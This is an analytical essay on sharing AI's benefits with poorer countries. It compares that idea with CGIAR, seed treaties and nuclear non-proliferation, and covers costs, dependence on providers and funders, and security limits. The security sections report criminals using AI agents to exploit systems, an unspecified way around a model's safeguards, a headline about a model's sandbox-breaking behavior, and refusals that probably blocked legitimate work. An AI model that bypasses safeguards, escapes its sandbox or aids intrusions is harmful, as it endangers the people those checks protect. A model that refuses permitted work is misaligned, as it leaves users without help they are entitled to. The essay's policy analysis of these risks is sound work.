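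Spending on AI and spending on power lines also compete less than they seem to. The World Bank and its partners aim to bring electricity to 300 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. The entire $3 billion that Guterres wants for his AI fund would add $10 a person to that effort. Sceptics can fairly answer that donors should compare what the next dollar achieves in each use, however small the sum, and that nobody knows what it would achieve in a network that does not exist. With rice, spending on research and spending on infrastructure supported each other, since IR8 needed fertiliser and good water control to reach its best yields.

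### What a health ministry would pay

Suppose a health ministry wants to give 10,000 health workers an AI assistant that answers questions about symptoms, doses and referrals. If each worker asks 20 questions a day, 250 days a year, that makes 50 million questions a year. Suppose each question uses 4,000 tokens, mostly for excerpts from the national treatment guidelines that the app sends to the model with the question. The ministry would need 200 billion tokens a year.

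The ministry could buy hosted access to a closed model, rent an open-weight model that a commercial cloud company runs, or run the same open-weight model itself. For the last option, if each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, an eight-chip server costs $175,200 a year. Each server is assumed to answer seven questions a second. If all the questions come within an eight-hour working day, they average about seven a second and might reach three times that at busy moments. The ministry therefore rents three servers and a spare. It also hires five engineers at $40,000 each.

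The $0.07 price in the table was observed in late 2024. The rest are round assumptions that a real ministry would replace with quotes from suppliers.

| Item | Assumed price | Cost a year | Cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model at GPT-3.5's level | $0.07 per million tokens | $14,000 | $1.40 |
| Open-weight model on a commercial cloud | $0.50 per million tokens | $100,000 | $10 |
| Hosted model near the frontier | $5 per million tokens | $1,000,000 | $100 |
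| Open-weight model that the ministry runs | Four servers and five engineers | About $900,000 | $90 |
| Phones, mobile data and training, needed in every case | $100 per worker | $1,000,000 | $100 |

At the late 2022 price of $20 per million tokens, the first row would have cost $4 million. That row's model is far weaker than today's models, and a careful ministry would probably not trust it with questions about doses.

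Hosting the open-weight model on its own servers costs the ministry nine times as much as renting it. The ministry's servers have work for only 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while a cloud company can serve other customers on nights and weekends. With these numbers, self-hosting is cheaper only if a comparable hosted model costs more than $4.50 per million tokens. If the workers asked half as many questions, the cost of renting would halve, but the cost of self-hosting would fall by only about a fifth, because the ministry would still need three servers and all five engineers.

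A ministry might accept the extra cost if the law barred it from sending patient data abroad, or if it feared that a foreign supplier would cut it off. Renting an open-weight model partly removes the second worry, because the ministry can move the same model to another host.

The last row of the table strongly supports the sceptics. Phones, mobile data and training cost ten times as much as the rented open-weight model, and are useless where workers cannot charge a phone. But the table leaves out the cost of making the assistant good enough to use. Suppose it costs $2 million to translate the guidelines, collect examples in local languages and run a proper trial. A ministry acting alone would pay twenty times its yearly bill for the rented model. Ten ministries whose countries have similar diseases and overlapping languages could share much of the work and might pay a few hundred thousand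 dollars each.

### Would a network be redundant?

Dennis and colleagues list redundancy as the first challenge to benefit-sharing. If markets alone will spread AI's benefits widely and quickly, a programme to spread them adds nothing. Populations and incomes are growing in poor countries, so companies have more reason each year to seek customers there.

On this view, a network deserves credit only for benefits that would not have happened without it. The Hausa speech data set would cost $10 million and be worth $15 million to the five governments together, or $1.5 million a year assuming the value arrives evenly over ten years. If a company would have published an equally good data set two years later, the governments would have paid $10 million for two extra years of use, worth $3 million. They would break even only if the company took nearly seven years.

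Dennis and colleagues reply that markets may deliver the benefits late or only in part. They point to analyses in which rich countries gain sooner or more, and to people who lack the computers and connections that AI requires. Deliberate sharing could make the spread more likely and faster. Delay matters most where people have only one chance to benefit. For example, an AI reading tutor that arrives ten years late misses every child who left primary school in the meantime.

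Defenders of a network can also point out that merchants sold seed long before IRRI existed but did little to breed the crops that poor farmers ate. Poor farmers had little to spend. A farmer who bought a new rice variety could also save seed from the harvest and never buy again, so a breeding company could not recover its costs. Private breeders did invest in hybrid maize, because its saved seed yields poorly and farmers buy new seed each year.

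The first reason does not apply to hosted AI, because the provider can charge for every use, but the second does. Both reasons apply to an open data set or a published trial, which anyone can copy. The comparison with seed therefore supports paying for data, testing and adaptation more than paying for access to models.

Improving a general model for one use may also help with others, whereas better wheat does nothing for cassava. For example, a company that improves its model for American lawyers may make it somewhat better in Hausa without trying to. But the World Bank found that AI answers questions about public services better in English-speaking countries, even after allowing for income. If each new generation of models narrows that gap without outside help, a network that spent its money on languages would be paying for something its members would soon get for free. Someone would still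 need to pay for testing whether an assistant gives safe advice in a rural clinic.

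## The case that donor-funded networks create dependence

Other critics of an AI network worry more about control than about waste. After decades of foreign aid, they expect funders to choose the research subjects and the owners of the seeds, chips or models to set the terms on which others use them. In their view, a government that can call on foreign experts also has less reason to train and pay its own, so its institutions weaken and it struggles when those experts leave.

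### Food sovereignty and digital justice

Critics of the Green Revolution often speak of food sovereignty, the ability of communities and nations to choose how they feed themselves. Much of their recent criticism concerns the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA), which the Gates and Rockefeller Foundations started in 2006. AGRA promoted commercial seed and fertiliser and aimed to double yields and incomes for 30 million small farming households by 2020. That year, IATP, an American group that campaigns on farm policy, published an assessment by a researcher at Tufts University.

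The researcher argues that AGRA tied farmers to products they had to keep buying. Many could afford them only with help from their governments. Governments in AGRA's 13 main countries together spent nearly $1 billion a year on subsidies, while AGRA's own grants were $40 million to $50 million a year. Some farmers went into debt. In Malawi, one campaign group estimated that seed and fertiliser cost three times as much as the extra maize was worth. The subsidies also favoured maize over millet and sorghum, so farmers had less reason to plant their own varieties of those crops.

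The assessment's evidence on hunger is weaker. The number of undernourished people in the 13 countries rose from 100.5 million to 131.3 million between 2004–06 and 2016–18, but the countries' population grew by more than a third, so the share of people going hungry probably fell slightly. War, weather and food prices also affect national figures, so AGRA's effect cannot be isolated from them. The Tufts team asked AGRA for its monitoring data, and AGRA declined. The critics are persuasive on this point, because African farmers had no way to check what a programme designed for them had achieved.

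AGRA, which is not part of CGIAR, worked mainly on getting seed and fertiliser to farmers. Its package is more like hosted AI than IR8 seed, because users have to keep paying for it.

In July 2026 two coalitions of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made a similar argument to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance 26 (CADE, *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*). In a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy group that belongs to the Alliance, they argue that AI has strengthened "neocolonial structures of development". Poor countries supply minerals, energy, water and the badly paid labour that goes into training models, while a few American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity.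 That figure matches the estimate by Abecassis and colleagues.

In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre made the related complaint that developing countries may come to depend on foreign AI that companies trained on those countries' national data.

The coalitions want rich countries to pay for AI infrastructure and models led by people in poorer countries. They appeal to "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations under which all countries share a duty but rich ones must do more. They also want communities to have a say in how others use their data, and a worldwide halt to the sale and use of systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as remote biometric recognition.

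Their last demand is a "CERN for AI", in which a central hub would coordinate research centres in many places and give researchers from developing countries access to computing power. So these critics also want a publicly funded network, as long as poorer countries have real control over it. They do not say how to stop the governments that fund it from steering it.

Some people who work on benefit-sharing have the same worry. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), Snoeij and Joanna Wiaterek, who helped write the benefit-sharing framework by Adan and colleagues, warn that benefit-sharing can reproduce dependence. They also warn that competition between the United States and China is turning it into a tool of influence, much like foreign aid.

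### Who decides how CGIAR spends its money

Donors have funded CGIAR for more than fifty years, so its accounts are a good test of the claim that funders choose the research. Donors can pay into a common pool, either for the whole network or for one of its shared programmes. They can also give directly to a single centre, usually for a particular project.

Only about a third of CGIAR's money goes to the network as a whole or to its established initiatives, according to *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research*, a June 2026 reform report by Cary Fowler of the Food Security Leadership Council and Shaun Coffey of the Crawford Fund. The split is similar at one of its centres, Alliance Bioversity International - CIAT. *Alliance Finances* puts the centre's 2024 spending at $187.1 million, of which 36 percent came through CGIAR's shared initiatives and 60 percent from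 grants made directly to the centre. CGIAR did not expect this to change soon. Even in an optimistic plan for 2025, it hoped for $442 million in pooled money and $780 million in direct grants, which would have made the pooled share only 36 percent.

Fowler and Coffey think earmarking damages the science. Donors follow fashions and like projects with quick results, while the basic work of a research institute lacks money. Scientists spend their time writing proposals and separate reports for each donor. Centres compete for grants when they should be working together. Fowler and Coffey ask each donor to give at least 75 percent of its regular research contribution as general support, either to CGIAR or to a centre.

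Fowler and Coffey also think CGIAR has taken on too many goals. Its current strategy has eight science programmes, another programme for spreading results, three "accelerators" and five "impact areas" that together cover 13 concepts, from biodiversity to jobs. They want the centres to return to raising farm productivity without harming the environment or people's health. They describe CGIAR's governance as top-heavy and expensive, and would replace its headquarters in southern France with a small team spread across the centres. They also want a review of possible mergers for any centre with a budget under $50 million.

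Their criticism is credible because both men have supported the centres for decades. But their remedy, general support, would only partly satisfy the food-sovereignty movement, because it would move decisions from donors to the centres' scientists and managers. Farmers would gain a say only if the centres chose to give them one. A donor's earmark can even help a neglected group, for instance by paying for work on millet when a centre would rather work on maize.

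The allocation of seats on CGIAR's governing council also favours donors. CGIAR's *SC24 Chair's Summary* (2026) lists 24 voting members at the council's June 2026 meeting. Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and the Gates Foundation each had a seat. The governments of Sub-Saharan Africa shared one, though the African Development Bank held another. India had its own seat and also belonged to a region that shared one. At the same meeting, the council approved a reform that put the chairs of the centres' boards on CGIAR's main board. It also promised to involve regional groups of national research organisations more in its discussions. The reform gives the centres more influence but does little to change the balance between donor and recipient governments.

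### What the American aid cuts did

Until 2025 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) was one of CGIAR's leading funders. The Trump administration froze USAID's spending early that year and later dismantled the agency. By June some centres had lost up to 40 percent of their funding, according to CGIAR's *Chair's Summary, SC22* (2025). The United States also said it could no longer fill its seat on the council.

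CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre in Mexico, had a $60 million budget gap, according to its director in the Pulitzer Center's *For the World's Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026). American universities also lost funding, and the director of an Illinois laboratory that had been developing dozens of soybean varieties for West African farmers had to close it and lay off 30 people. Such work is hard to restart because breeding takes many growing seasons and skilled staff find other jobs. Philip Pardey, an economist who studies agricultural research, expects the cuts to affect farm productivity in the 2030s and 2040s.

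CIMMYT then got some of the money back, mainly because the US was concerned about China. CIMMYT's director noticed more visits by Chinese scientists, businesspeople and officials during 2025. Mexican officials worried that China might offer to support the centre on condition that it move closer to China. In November the US State Department told Congress that this would give China valuable data and put the world's food supply at risk. It promised CIMMYT $32 million from a fund for countering Chinese influence. The payment covered just over half of the gap, and a former USAID official pointed out that it was a one-off.

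By June 2026 the United States was back on the council as a voting member, but the episode still supports the critics' warning about funders. One government's change of policy removed a large part of several centres' budgets within months, and its later decision to help depended on its rivalry with another power. Having many donors did not prevent the loss, because no other donor could quickly replace the largest ones.

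After the cuts, breeders still had the seed they had already received, so a national programme that held CIMMYT's wheat lines could go on planting, crossing and releasing them.

### Who owns the seed

For CGIAR's first two decades, it was unclear who owned its seed collections. Farmers and governments in many countries had given the samples, and the centres stored them and paid for their upkeep. The question became more pressing in 1992, when the Convention on Biological Diversity recognised that states have sovereign rights over the genetic resources in their territory.

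In 1994 twelve centres signed agreements with the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that placed their collections in trust for the international community. The centres continued to maintain and distribute the seed. They promised not to claim ownership of it or seek intellectual property rights over it, and had to ask recipients to do the same. A donor could therefore harm a genebank by ending its funding, but could not claim the collection.

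The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which governments adopted in 2001, later gave these arrangements a firmer legal basis. Its 155 parties share samples of 35 groups of crops and 29 forage plants through a common system. CGIAR's centres brought their collections into the system under agreements with the treaty's governing body. Breeders who want samples accept a standard contract, which the governing body adopted in 2006.

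Under the contract, published as ECPGR's *AEGIS SMTA*, the recipient may use the seed only for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture. It may not claim rights that would restrict others' access to the seed in the form received. If it sells a new variety bred from the seed, and a patent or contract stops others from freely using that variety for further research and breeding, it must pay 1.1 percent of its sales of the variety, less 30 percent. Payment is voluntary if others may freely use the variety for those purposes.

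Suppose a company sells $10 million of such a restricted variety in a year. It owes 1.1 percent of those sales ($110,000) minus 30 percent of that amount ($33,000), so it pays $77,000, or 0.77 percent of sales.

The company can instead pay 0.5 percent of its sales of every variety of the same crop for ten years, whether or not the varieties contain seed from the shared system. The table compares the two options.

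| The company's position | Calculation | Payment for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Sells $10 million of a restricted variety | 0.77% of $10 million | $77,000 |
| Sells $10 million of a variety that others may freely breed from | No payment required | $0 |
| Chooses the crop-wide option and sells only the $10 million variety | 0.5% of $10 million | $50,000 |
| Chooses the crop-wide option and sells $30 million of the crop in all | 0.5% of $30 million | $150,000 |

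The crop-wide option saves money only if restricted varieties bred from shared seed make up more than about 65 percent of the company's sales of that crop. A company can also easily avoid both payments by relying only on breeders' rights, which many countries use to protect new varieties. These rights stop rivals from selling a variety but let them use it in their own breeding.

### What users have paid

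The payments go into the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund, which supports projects in developing countries. According to FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025), the fund had received $36.9 million by May 2025, of which users of the seed had paid $824,680, or 2.2 percent. Nearly nine-tenths of the users' payments came from one Dutch vegetable-seed company, Nunhems. At a rate of 0.77 percent, the users' payments would correspond to about $107 million in sales over the life of the fund. The variety in the example alone would raise as much in payments in eleven years.

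The founders of the Benefit-sharing Fund wanted companies that profited from shared seed to pay something back, but 90 percent of its money has come from governments as voluntary aid, with Norway and Italy giving the most. By September 2025 the fund had invested $35 million in 108 projects in 78 developing countries, according to FAO's *The Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025). That is about $324,000 a project.

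Governments began trying to fix this in 2013. In November 2025, the treaty's governing body met in Lima to decide on a package of changes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) describes three main disputes.

Countries disagreed over how users should pay. Developing countries wanted every user to subscribe, which would bring in steadier income, while many rich countries wanted to keep the option of signing up for a single sample. They also disagreed over which crops to share. Rich countries proposed extending the system to all food and farm plants, but many developing countries were unwilling to offer more seed when so little money had come back.

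The hardest dispute was over digital sequence information, the record of a plant's genetic code. A company that downloads the code from a database may be able to use it in breeding without ordering the seed or accepting the contract. Developing countries wanted compulsory payments. Some rich countries said that the information fell outside the treaty and that payment should be voluntary. The South Centre's complaint about AI is similar, since a company that trains a model on a country's data can profit from it without owing that country anything.

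On the last evening the Swiss chair offered a compromise, which was to adopt a new contract and leave the payment rates until the next session. Most developing countries refused. They objected to the contents and to receiving a long legal text so late and only in English. Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025) report in *Seed Treaty* that the working group's draft had nearly 146 passages in brackets, marking disagreement, and that the chair's version had 42. Their organisation, the Third World Network, opposed the deal, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin also records the complaints about secrecy. Switzerland replied that the negotiations had been open for twelve years.

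The governing body reached no agreement, so the old contract stays in force. Delegates also could not agree on a funding target. At the United States' suggestion, they deleted a paragraph noting that the private sector had made no voluntary contributions in 2024 and 2025.

The treaty has been much better at keeping seed available than at raising money from those who profit from the seed. The 1994 agreements required little change from the centres, which already gave seed away. Collecting payments depends on companies reporting their sales, and companies have a reason to arrange their business so that they owe nothing. Plans to use companies' future profits to spread the benefits of AI would probably face the same problem, especially if the companies helped define which profits counted.

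### Depending on a provider, a funder or a rival power

In AI, "dependence" covers several risks, and protection against one may be useless against another. The health ministry that wants an AI assistant for its health workers is again an example.

If the ministry buys hosted access, it depends on a provider that can end the service at short notice. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice that it would block their access to its models from 9 July. Chinese companies quickly offered replacements, but developers in a smaller country might not have had any. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions on China to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms.

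Users of ordinary software can also lose access because of foreign sanctions. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara was operating legally in India. It went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

None of these cases involved schools or clinics in a poor country, and a provider would have little to gain from cutting off such users. Withdrawing a service can also do good. In September 2025 Microsoft ended some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. A health or education ministry can reduce its risk from a withdrawal by negotiating a notice period and keeping an open-weight model ready as a replacement.

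If a donor-funded network maintains the assistant, the ministry depends on the network's funders. When their money stops, the assistant may keep working for a while, but nobody updates it when treatment guidelines change or checks whether its advice is still safe. A sudden cut would hurt an AI network sooner than CGIAR, because someone has to pay for the computers every month, while seed that has already reached farmers costs CGIAR nothing. Keeping a spare model would not help much, since the ministry would have lost the people who test and maintain it. The ministry would need several funders with long commitments, or enough staff of its own to take over the work.

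The ministry may also depend on another country's technology, however many suppliers it uses. If they are all American, one decision in Washington could affect them all. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply. Within four months, governments planning data centres saw their expected supply of chips restricted and then freed, with no say in either decision.

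Both leading powers now court such governments. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting American AI. Groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the US government can support them with loans and diplomacy. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. He said China wanted to share its experience and products, especially with developing countries.

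A ministry with few engineers would find it convenient to get its chips, model and applications as a package from one group of companies. But the package would be hard to leave, because replacing one part may mean replacing the rest. A membership organisation might make a country less dependent, though China would have strong influence over one that it founded and hosted.

Competition between the two powers can also help recipients, as it helped CIMMYT. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its position as OpenAI's second-largest market to demand access to frontier systems and help building its own. Countries with smaller markets would have to bargain together to get similar terms, and they could lose their advantage if the two powers stopped competing for them.

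### What self-reliance would cost

Defenders of shared research reply that doing without it also has drawbacks. The health ministry would pay far more to run a model itself than to rent one, and a country with its own data centre would still have to import the chips.

Countries have never been self-sufficient in crops. The rice variety IR8 had one parent from Indonesia and one from Taiwan. If every government kept its seed for its own breeders, every breeder would have less to work with. The countries that refused to share more crops in Lima had good reason to distrust the deal, but their own breeders also lose when fewer samples circulate. Rich organisations depend on the exchange too. An executive at Bayer, the world's largest seller of seeds and farm chemicals, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that his company relies on CIMMYT to spot new crop diseases early.

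There is also evidence against the claim that foreign research weakens a country's own institutions. In the 1960s Indian breeders selected two of their most successful wheat varieties, Kalyan Sona and Sonalika, from lines that came from Mexico. India, Brazil and China all received material from the international centres and are now among the world's largest funders of agricultural research. China spends twice as much on it as the United States. CGIAR says Türkiye's national programme is helping to spread improved wheat across Central Asia, though it says this in a summary that thanks Türkiye for hosting a meeting.

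These are large countries that invested heavily in their own scientists, and they might have built strong programmes without the centres. They still use the centres' material, so free exchange has made them stronger but not independent. Their success is weak evidence about small countries with only a handful of breeders, which may lose the best of them to well-paid jobs at an international centre.

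The form of the help probably mattered too. National programmes received unfinished breeding lines, so their scientists learned by adapting them. A country's engineers learn much less from buying a finished AI service. They would learn more from a model they could retrain, along with the data and test results needed to judge whether their version was better.

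## The case for limiting what is shared on security grounds

People who put security first worry most about AI models that users can download, retrain and keep, because those users can include criminals and hostile states. Critics of dependence want countries to have these same models.

### Why a model differs from seed

IRRI gave IR8 rice seed to any Philippine farmer who came for it. It did not need to ask what they wanted it for because, although new varieties did some harm in ordinary use, nobody could use the seed to attack people.

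A general AI model is dual-use, meaning the same abilities serve helpful and harmful purposes. If a model can find security flaws in the software that holds a clinic's patient records, the clinic's engineers could use it to fix those flaws, and a criminal could use it to break in. Both might type the same request, so the model's provider often cannot tell them apart. Chemistry and biology raise a similar problem. Ho and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that AI systems could already advance drug discovery and reinvent dangerous chemicals.

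A few bad users also matter much more with AI than with seed. If ten out of a million farmers misuse new seed, the damage is tiny beside the extra harvest. But if a model could help someone start an epidemic, ten bad users out of a million might do more harm than all the others do good. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm from some kinds of benefit-sharing could outweigh the benefits. They add that poor countries might suffer most, because they have less money to prepare for a disaster or respond to one.

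If a developer discovers a danger after publishing a model's weights, it cannot shut off the copies as it could a hosted model, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The International Rice Research Institute could not recall its seed either, but it could breed a better variety, which farmers then had good reason to adopt. A safer model would not replace a dangerous one in the same way, because an attacker would have no reason to switch.

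### What attackers can do with AI

How much this matters depends on what models can do, and the evidence is stronger for hacking than for biology.

In a forecast to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to make intrusions more frequent and more damaging, mostly by improving methods that attackers already used. It thought that only highly capable states would soon be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations, but that capable open-source models would probably lower the barriers for others.

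By November 2026 the centre was describing real attacks that used AI agents, programs that carry out long series of steps on their own. In its account, quoted by its chief technology officer in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), the agents searched organisations' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and tried to exploit them in quick succession. Some services went down, and in some cases the attackers gained a foothold inside the network. They ran the agents on cheap open models or bought access to hosted ones from illegal resellers. The weaknesses were all familiar and the tools were ordinary, but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. So open models already help attackers, but organisations can still stop many of these attacks by fixing known weaknesses.

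The strongest closed models can also find flaws that nobody knew about. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Record reports that a British assessment rated the model above any the assessors had tested before, though they stressed that their tests had significant limitations and were hard to compare with real attacks. In June the spy agencies of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned that the best models could outpace existing cybersecurity practice within months, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026).

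So many critical flaws were disclosed in October that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But a surge in disclosures partly reflects defenders finding and reporting flaws. Lambert also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working".

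Evidence on biological risk is thinner. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had firm evidence that its model could give such help. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill that a model does not supply. Dennis and colleagues call the danger contentious but worrying.

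Defence, however, is slower in biology than in software. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to reach everyone. The case for withholding biological abilities therefore rests on how bad a single event could be, since there is no record of biological attacks comparable to the record of hacking.

### Ordering the forms of sharing by risk

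The ways of sharing AI's benefits pass on very different amounts of dangerous capability. The table runs from the least to the most.

| What a network shares | What it can monitor | What it can withdraw | What the recipient can build on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Spending, through audits | Future payments | Whatever the money buys |
| Finished results, such as forecasts, medicines and crop varieties | The result, before release; little afterwards | Future deliveries | The result, for instance by crossing a new variety with local ones |
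| Narrow applications, such as a crop-disease classifier | Use, if the network hosts the application | Access, if the network hosts it | Services built around one task |
| Hosted access to a general model | Accounts and requests | Access, at any time | Local software that sends requests to the model |
| Open weights | Almost nothing | Future versions only | The model itself, which the recipient can alter freely |
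| The means to train models: chips, methods and skilled staff | Computing in a shared data centre, but not what people do with their knowledge | Computing time, but not knowledge | New models of the recipient's own |

The order has exceptions. A government could spend the money on chips, and a narrow tool that designs proteins or finds software flaws may be more dangerous than an old general model. A network would therefore have to judge each tool by what it can do.

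Recipients learn most from the forms of sharing that the network is least able to monitor and withdraw. Crop breeders hardly faced this conflict, because the unfinished breeding lines that local scientists learned most from were no more dangerous than finished varieties.

Sharing finished results instead of the model avoids most of the danger. A network could run a restricted model on a member's problem, check the answer and hand over only the drought forecast or the new crop variety. The member would then have to return to the network each time it needed a new result.

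Hosted access leaves more room for compromise. Dennis and colleagues recommend "structured access", in which the provider keeps the model on its own computers and limits how far outside developers can change its behaviour. The provider could also offer an older model, or reserve its strongest one for approved users. Computing power allows a similar compromise, because a cloud company can classify the work on its chips and check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Future chips might enforce such limits themselves, but Dennis and colleagues say this needs much more research.

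The benefit-sharing framework by Adan and colleagues makes preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities one of its three pillars. It defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Money for electricity or a tested reading tutor easily meets that condition, and Dennis and colleagues think donors could immediately pay for digital infrastructure and applications aimed at development goals.

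A network that adapts public models adds little to what attackers can already download, so the security case for limiting sharing applies mainly to abilities that public models do not yet have. The case for restricting any one ability weakens as open models come closer to matching it.

### How Anthropic restricted its strongest models

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models in 2026 shows how restricted release can work, and how suddenly the rules can change.

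In early June Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet security requirements first. The company estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic did not publish a list of countries, but Business Today (2026) repeats the Financial Times's list of Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Most of these are non-frontier states, but only India is not rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the Japanese government and several financial institutions in Japan received access. By contrast, Anthropic offers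 its ordinary Claude service in many poor countries, including Burundi, Chad and Haiti.

The company then launched two newer models. Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards meant to block misuse in areas such as hacking, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched the models off for all customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

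The order gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. But it suspected that no provider could yet make its safeguards impossible to bypass. A network offering hosted access would have to assume that some users will get past its safeguards, so it would also need to watch for misuse and respond to it.

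The Wire noted that India lost access only days after reports that it was among the chosen countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in America's use of export controls in its client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Two weeks later, the US government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the government had lifted the controls by 1 July, still without explaining them.

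Restricted access has continued since then. In September the European Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency had received Mythos 5 for testing, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). In November Anthropic released new versions of both models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, though Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. If so, many of the earlier refusals probably blocked legitimate work.

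### Trading benefits for safety

Dennis and colleagues discuss two security risks, misuse and a competitive race. If benefit-sharing helps more companies or states compete at the frontier, each may feel more pressure to cut safety testing and release models early, for fear of losing to a rival that takes more risks.

Sharing the benefits of AI can also slow a race by leaving the losers better off. Sharing technology can instead encourage a state to race by raising its chance of success, so the form of help matters more than the amount. Suppose a state could spend $30 billion on a frontier programme that has a 10 percent chance of bringing in $400 billion. The programme is worth $10 billion on average after costs, so the state does better to stay out if a leading state offers it $20 billion in benefits for doing so. But if the leader shares technology that raises the chance of success to 15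 percent, the programme is worth $30 billion on average, and the state does better to race even if it forfeits the $20 billion.

This reasoning underlies proposals for powerful states, above all the United States, to share AI's benefits in exchange for safety commitments. The leading state might offer money, monitored access to its best models, protection against attack or a seat at important meetings. In return, other states would adopt common safety rules, stop dangerous models from spreading or give up their own risky programmes. If the leading state did not fear its rivals, it could also spend more time on testing.

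Some supporters of these deals distinguish between sharing benefits and sharing power. A state shares benefits when it gives others something useful without much changing the balance of power, for instance by paying for a power grid or letting their scientists use a monitored model. It shares power when it strengthens others relative to itself, by giving them a frontier model's weights or a veto over the model's use. The two overlap, since a large enough payment that the giver cannot take back also confers power.

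A state with a serious frontier programme might refuse to give it up for benefits alone, because it would then have to trust the leading state completely. Most poor countries have no such programme to give up. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have more to offer, since America needs their help to control the supply of advanced chips. A system based on bargaining could therefore give the best terms to countries that need them least. It might also encourage states to speed up dangerous projects so that others will offer them benefits to stop.

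The promise must also be credible. In the example, a state that sees only a 40 percent chance of receiving the $20 billion would value the offer at $8 billion and choose its own programme. The June suspension will not have helped, since Washington cut off the users it had reason to reassure and did not say why. Cheating would be easier to notice if states made deals in small steps and inspected each other. But if one state's AI ever gave it an overwhelming lead, that state could break its promises with few consequences.

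### The nuclear precedent

Governments have previously shared a dangerous technology in return for limits on its use. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to help other countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote these uses and to check that nobody diverted material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament.

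The main success is that few countries have built nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them within a decade or so, but today only nine do. This is partly because of inspections and help with civilian nuclear technology, but also because weapons programmes are expensive and the superpowers protected their allies. It is hard to separate the effects of these causes.

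India's first nuclear test, in 1974, was the main failure. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes but did not have to accept international inspections of it. India made the plutonium for the test in that reactor and called the test a peaceful explosion. The suppliers could stop further help, as Canada did, but could not take back the plutonium or what India's scientists had learned.

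In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) adapts the nuclear non-proliferation system to AI. An international agency would promote access to AI and check that countries regulate their frontier developers properly. Only countries that passed this check would be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips may therefore be easier to control than nuclear equipment.

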